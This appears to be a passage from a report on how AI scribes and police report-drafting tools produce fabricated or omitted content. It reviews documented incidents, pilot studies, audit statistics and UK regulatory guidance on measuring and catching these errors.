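| "Null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis | Demyelination | Distortion | Entailment, against a correct transcript |
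| A prescription for one drug | A different drug with a similar name | Distortion | Medical-term error rate, or a check against the patient's record |
| The patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | (nothing) | Omission | Fact-by-fact coverage |
| (nothing about Prozac) | The doctor told the patient to continue taking Prozac | Fabricated content | Claim precision |

The demyelination case may be the misdiagnosis the healthcare worker found. The missing "null", like the lost "no" in "no chest pain", would barely change the WER of a whole consultation.

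These accounts cannot give an error rate, because people chose to share them and there is no count of the notes they came from. Patients probably notice a drug they never took more readily than a missing instruction, which would make fabrications look more common than they are. One person wrote that an AI-assisted clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

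Many patients may not know that there is an AI note to check. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one.

In another account, a patient with a communication disability read the AI notes in the NHS app and found that they did not match what the patient had intended to say. If the software captured the patient's words correctly, the note would pass a check against the recording and still misrepresent the patient. The same can happen when a note accurately records an interpreter's mistake.

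The most detailed individual case comes from Australia. Cockburn (2026) reported it for ABC News in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, and Gefen (2026) gives a fuller account in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*. Rebecca Green agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read the letter the urologist had written to her family doctor. It recorded that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which she says she has never taken, and suggested that the microdosing could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

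The known harm is Green's distress and worry. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would affect her case. Gefen does not report any effect on the case. The letter could also have caused medical harm, because a doctor who accepted its explanation for the bleeding might have stopped looking for another.

The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not determine how the mushrooms got into it. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription, so the AI scribe is the likely cause, but nobody has confirmed this. A saved recording and transcript could have shown whether the speech recogniser misheard something or the language model added it. A claim precision check against the recording would have flagged the statement, and VeriFact would probably have labelled it "Not Addressed" if Green's earlier records didn't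 mention mushrooms.

None of these reports confirms a physical injury to a patient. An injury could have come up at an inquest or in a private settlement without reaching the press. It could also have gone unrecognised, since a doctor who treats a patient based on a false entry may never learn that it was false.

### Social workers' case notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, published a study of AI transcription in social work in February 2026. The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Many reported saving time. The institute described current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

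In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker (2026) of the institute describes social workers catching false reports of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) and passages of "gibberish". CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation have appeared in official records. A false warning left on file could influence later decisions about a person's care, while one that a social worker deletes takes only a few minutes of their time. Neither account identifies anyone harmed by a false warning.

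Measuring claim precision against an accurate transcript would reveal a false warning, but not the omission of a real mention of suicide, which may be more dangerous. Interviews cannot show how often either error happens, because social workers can report only the errors they noticed.

Social workers probably vary in how many errors they notice. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ greatly in how reliable they think the tools are. Someone who trusts the software is likely to check it less. According to CARE, the study found that 85 local authorities were using such tools, so even a rare error could affect many people.

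### The police officer and the frog

In November 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, began testing two programs that draft reports from body-camera recordings. One of them, Draft One from the police equipment company Axon, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, according to FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police*. A Heber City sergeant explained that the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

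FOX 13 published the frog story on 19 December 2025 and placed the incident earlier that month, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives an earlier, different version. Heber City's police chief told the city council about the frog in late October, before his department began its trial of the software. He had heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In that version the film was *Harry Potter*, and a magic book that granted wishes also appeared.

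One story probably changed as people retold it, though there could have been two incidents. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) relies on FOX 13, so it is not independent confirmation. Two named police officers support the claim that an AI draft said an officer turned into a frog, but the place, date and film are uncertain. The draft may no longer exist, because Draft One does not keep its original drafts.

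No harm followed, and the error was absurd enough for anyone reading the draft to spot. It would be harder for an automatic measure to detect, because the software may have heard the film correctly:

- WER could be close to zero if the reference transcript included the film's dialogue.
- Claim precision could be perfect if the transcript contained a line about turning into a frog and nothing to show that it came from a film.
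- Speaker scores would help only if the reference marked the film's voices as separate from those of the people present.

A language model judging the report would probably flag the frog as implausible, but it might not flag a line from a crime drama about someone having a gun.

Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft, and officers must correct them before they can continue. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County considered the setting essential but found that it reduced the time savings, and decided not to keep the software after a free trial. Heber City had the setting turned off, and its chief told The Park Record that he had not known about it. According to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), his department was using AI to draft reports by May 2026, and the chief said a report that once took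 an hour now took about ten minutes. Officers review the drafts, but how many errors they catch is unknown, partly because there may be no original draft to compare with the final report.

### Allegations in the Sharp HealthCare suit

In late November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over its use of an AI scribe from Abridge. Becker's Hospital Review, which obtained the complaint, reports in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* that Saucedo alleges a Sharp clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent. He learned of the recording when he read his medical notes.

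The complaint also alleges that the notes were false because Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", including in cases where patients say this never happened (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Saucedo wants damages, corrections to medical records and an order that would stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. The proposed class action estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. According to the news site ArcaMax, it cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Sharp has declined to comment on the pending case.

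A similar suit from April 2026 against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, concerns recording without consent. TechTarget does not report any claim about invented text in that suit.

Even if the allegation against Sharp is true, a language model may not have invented the sentence about consent, because "automatically inserted" could describe standard text that the software adds to every note. The sentence would still be fabricated content if nobody mentioned consent in the conversation, and it would recur far more often than a model's occasional inventions. It would lower the notes' claim precision unless the evaluators had removed standard text before scoring.

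The recording would be important evidence, but it might not settle whether the note's account of consent is true, because someone could have asked for consent in the waiting room or on a form before the recording started. According to the complaint, the clinic acknowledged recording Saucedo and told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion.

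## Measuring errors once a tool is in use

A hospital that uses an AI scribe every day rarely has a reference transcript or an expert's checklist to score the notes against, and the recordings may not be kept for long. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. The hospital can still audit a sample of notes, ask clinicians to rate their drafts, track how much they edit them, and collect incident reports. Unless an auditor listens to the recording, these methods count only the errors that somebody noticed.

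### Physicians who rate their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* uses ratings from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues, who ran the pilot, asked each of the 31 physicians to rate ten drafts of their own notes on each of two days. Ten was meant to cover most of a day's clinic, which made it harder to pick out only the good or bad notes. Most physicians rated fewer, so the team received 356 of a possible 620 ratings, from a total of 7,545 notes.

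The form had four questions. The physicians graded any error on the harm scale mentioned earlier, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm).

| Error type | What the physician had to decide | Notes affected | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Is anything missing that you would have included? | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Did the AI make up something that nobody discussed? | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
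| Accidental inclusion | Did something from the visit get in by accident, or under the wrong person? | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | Could the wording lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group? | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained at least one error graded 4 or 5. One note wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Recording a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's was graded 2. This is the same kind of mistake as the daughter's bowel cancer in the invented consultation.

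These rates are probably underestimates. The physicians compared the draft with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and did not replay the recording. The table also leaves out errors graded 0. One of those was a fabrication, advice about substance abuse that the physician never gave, but the physician thought the error harmless.

Hallucinations were about twice as likely as omissions to be serious (9 of 41 against 7 of 64), as in Asgari and colleagues' audit. In that audit, however, major omissions far outnumbered major hallucinations, while here the two were about equal. The numbers here are small, and omissions may also be harder to notice from memory.

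Taylor and colleagues also combined the four grades into a quality score. Each question is worth 1 point, minus 0.2 for each step of severity, so a perfect note scores 4. A note with a single error of the worst kind still scores 3. The median was 4.0, and only 11 notes scored below 3, so the count of serious errors is a better measure of safety than the score.

The form's main advantage is that it took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Harvey and colleagues used a similar method for 494 of more than 25,600 notes in Hawaii. Clinicians gave 86.6% of those notes a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and 4.7% a 1 or 2. The ratings don't distinguish a wrong dose from a clumsy phrase, so they can't be compared with the California figures.

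### What an edit rate measures

Software can record every change that a clinician makes to a draft, so edit rates cost almost nothing to collect. The vendor in the California pilot calculated

edit rate = words added, replaced or deleted / words in the final note

This is the formula for word error rate, with the signed note as the reference, so it also ignores how much each change matters.

Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit rates for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. Physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

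A low edit rate may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it carefully. A high rate may reflect changes of style as well as corrections. The pilot's three ear, nose and throat doctors gave all 26 notes they rated a perfect 4. Yet in the 21 of their notes with edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, the highest figure of any specialty. They were presumably rewriting accurate notes to suit their own style. In the Hawaiian ratings, clinicians called 200 notes extremely accurate, but only 104 of the 494 notes needed no editing, so they must have edited at least 96 notes that they considered extremely accurate.

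Correction habits vary among British doctors as well. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 GPs who used AI scribes, 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation and 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Unless the second group had much better software, some of the difference must come from how carefully the doctors read or how much they care about wording.

Edit rates are more useful as a reason to look further. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, since a change could mean physicians have become less vigilant. A hospital could check some of the unedited notes against their recordings before the vendor deletes them. If those notes contain as many errors as the rest, the physicians are not reading them. The California study could not test this because Taylor and colleagues had not yet linked the edit rates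 to the physicians' ratings.

### A randomised trial and a hospital pilot

A randomised trial is the best way to measure whether a scribe saves time, but it isn't necessarily better than other studies at measuring errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla's scribe or no scribe for two months. Its main outcome was time spent writing notes, which fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to no scribe and did not change significantly with DAX.

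The safety data came from the physicians' reports, which recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians also rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, averaging 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which the trial summarises as "occasionally". These ratings can't be converted into an error rate, because one physician may use "occasionally" to mean one note in ten and another to mean one in a hundred.

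The trial had only one adverse event, which is somewhat reassuring. The physicians used the scribes in about 15,250 visits, so if nobody reported a serious event, the true rate of *reported* serious events is unlikely to be above one in 5,000. But the trial lasted only two months, and harm from a false note can go unrecognised or come much later.

Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, tested four scribes between July and November 2025, according to Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026). Oxford University Hospitals' *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026) announced "consistently accurate clinical records with only minor edits needed". The trust's evaluation report gives a less tidy picture. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026) quotes these figures from it:

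- Almost all drafts needed some editing, and 37.3% needed it for accuracy.
- In 398 logged uses, clinicians made 126 edits to correct clinical information, 43 for spelling or grammar and 24 to remove hallucinations.
- In the final survey, 44.4% of users said they had met at least one hallucination.

The hallucinations included advice that nobody gave, an extra person in the room, and invented growth measurements and centiles, which show how a child's size compares with other children's. A false centile could make a child who is failing to grow look healthy. The trust found that the more significant hallucinations were most common in complex consultations and those with several voices. In the GP survey, 38% also reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

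Either 6% (24 edits in 398 uses) or 44.4% could be quoted as the hallucination rate. The figures are compatible because, if 6% of drafts contain a hallucination, a clinician who uses the tool nine or ten times has about a 44% chance of meeting at least one. Buyers need the 6% figure, which is the rate per draft, because the 44.4% mostly reflects how often people used the software.

### How many notes to audit

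An audit that finds nothing wrong may simply have been too small. If a share p of all notes contains a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the sample can't reasonably rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a check of 100 notes finds no serious errors, the true share of notes with one could still be about 3%. In a pilot the size of California's, that would be about 226 notes with a serious error in two months.

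When the sample contains errors, the usual summary is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true error rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

| Audit result | True rates it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| No serious errors in 30 notes | 0 to 9.5% |
| No serious errors in 100 notes | 0 to 3.0% |
| No serious errors in 300 notes | 0 to 1.0% |
| Serious errors in 19 of 356 notes (Taylor and colleagues) | 3.4% to 8.2% |
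| Errors of any kind in 32 of 115 notes (Fox and colleagues, stricter reviewer) | 20.5% to 36.6% |

Taylor and colleagues' result implies that between about 260 and 620 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, if the rated notes were typical. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats the notes as independent, but each physician rated about 11 of them, and one physician's notes probably resemble each other. The physicians were also volunteers, so their notes may not be typical.

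Detecting a change in the error rate can take hundreds of notes. Suppose that 5% of notes contain a serious error and an update to the vendor's language model doubles this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, a hospital would have to audit about 430 notes from before the update and another 430 from after it. Few hospitals could have clinicians audit that many notes for every update. An LLM judge could read more notes, and clinicians could then check a sample of its verdicts.

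A larger sample also doesn't correct for changes in the review standard. In Fox and colleagues' sample of 115 notes, sampling error could move the result by about eight points either way, far less than changing the instruction did. A hospital that wants to track its error rate over time first needs to settle on one instruction, one set of reviewers and one severity scale.

### Whether signing a note catches its errors

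Almost every hospital relies on the clinician who reviews and signs a draft to catch its errors. The best-controlled evidence on how well this works comes from studies that plant errors, because the researchers then know how many there were to find. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients mentioned earlier, physicians missed between two thirds and three quarters of the planted errors.

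The physicians in the experiment reviewed messages, whereas a physician reviewing a note has just seen the patient and might do better. But physicians in an experiment probably read more carefully than a physician at the end of a clinic session.

A planted-error test could also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch a share c of planted errors and correct k real ones, about k/c − k real errors are left, assuming both kinds are equally hard to spot. Oxford's clinicians removed 24 hallucinations from the 398 notes. If they caught only between a quarter and a third of those present, between 48 and 72 remained. Their actual catch rate is unknown, so 24 is only a minimum.

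The police software Draft One has a setting that deliberately inserts obvious errors into drafts. Such errors test whether an officer opened the draft, but testing whether the officer checked it would require subtle errors. A hospital that planted subtle errors in real notes would need a reliable way to remove them, so practice notes would be safer.

Physicians probably pay less attention to AI-written notes as they come to trust them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics that a physician who has just had 49 perfect notes will not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The article also mentions anecdotal reports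 of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes.

Wachter suggests marking a draft green where the system is certain, and yellow where it couldn't make out a word or found a contradiction. This could help reviewers find errors, though a fluent invention marked green might get even less scrutiny than it does now. Vendors have published little that would show whether this would work. Biro, Pines and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that few vendors provide systematic evidence of how clinicians detect errors in their products. Two of the paper's five authors work for Suki, a vendor, so this criticism comes partly from within the industry.

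### What authorities ask hospitals to measure

England has some of the most detailed instructions. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, whose third version appeared on 29 July 2026, tells adopters to find out what evidence a supplier has of its product's accuracy, including error and omission rates measured with the kind of people who will use it. Once the product is in use, adopters should audit notes, review incident reports and compare observed performance with what the supplier reported, collecting and analysing the data independently of the manufacturer. An edit rate that only the vendor can supply, as in the California pilot, would not satisfy this guidance.

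The guidance leaves each organisation to define its own accuracy measures and doesn't specify how many notes to audit. One supplier could therefore report errors per sentence to a hospital while another reports errors per note. NHS England's registry of suppliers doesn't solve this, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

On the same day, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set out which scribes count as devices. The answer depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. These are four of the examples in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026):

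| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to edit before saving | No |
| Works identically, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments to the summary | Yes |
| Saves its text to the record and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, draws a similar line with its rule, mentioned earlier, on diagnoses that the clinician did not state. In the UK, however, an accidental diagnosis does not turn a scribe into a device, because the MHRA says that unintended output doesn't in itself change a product's purpose. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination by design. Two scribes could therefore add "anxiety" to identical notes, and only the one intended to suggest diagnoses would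 be regulated as a device.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to this approach, arguing that AI scribes select what is important enough to include, so their summaries influence clinical decisions whatever the manufacturer intended. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts, and calls for systems to detect harm.

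The college also points out that suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices to join the NHS registry. Dropping this requirement probably removes little independent testing, because only Class IIa devices and above need certification by an outside body. The bigger loss is data, because manufacturers must monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but these duties don't cover a scribe that only summarises. Suppliers to the NHS in England still have to meet its clinical safety standard, and staff can still report errors through their local incident system, though such reports again depend on somebody noticing the errors.

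NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS leaders, lists what boards should have in place. Users must review and approve anything the software generates before relying on it for patient care. Incident reporting has to be clear, and organisations should consider *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Contracts should give the hospital the right to monitor performance and manage changes throughout the term, including when the supplier updates its AI model. These rights matter after an update because an audit of the old model may be a poor guide to how the new one performs.

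Other authorities also rely mainly on the clinician's review. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, finds that this reliance is the documents' clearest point of agreement, but that they differ on what a review must achieve. One Australian body wants clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while another stresses that clinicians remain responsible for the quality of the record. Manitoba's medical regulator requires clinicians to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record. According to the analysis, automation bias and changing models make clinician review an unstable safeguard.

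A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review all the records it generates. Some health care lawyers think the law covers any note that AI helped to write, according to Medical Economics. Requiring review produces no data on errors unless somebody also checks how well the reviews work.

Hospitals that ask for suppliers' error rates will find few independent figures to compare them with. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review screened more than 1,400 studies of AI scribes and found six that met its criteria for rigorous real-world evidence. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Edinburgh said the questions that still need research include how the risks of scribes compare with human error.
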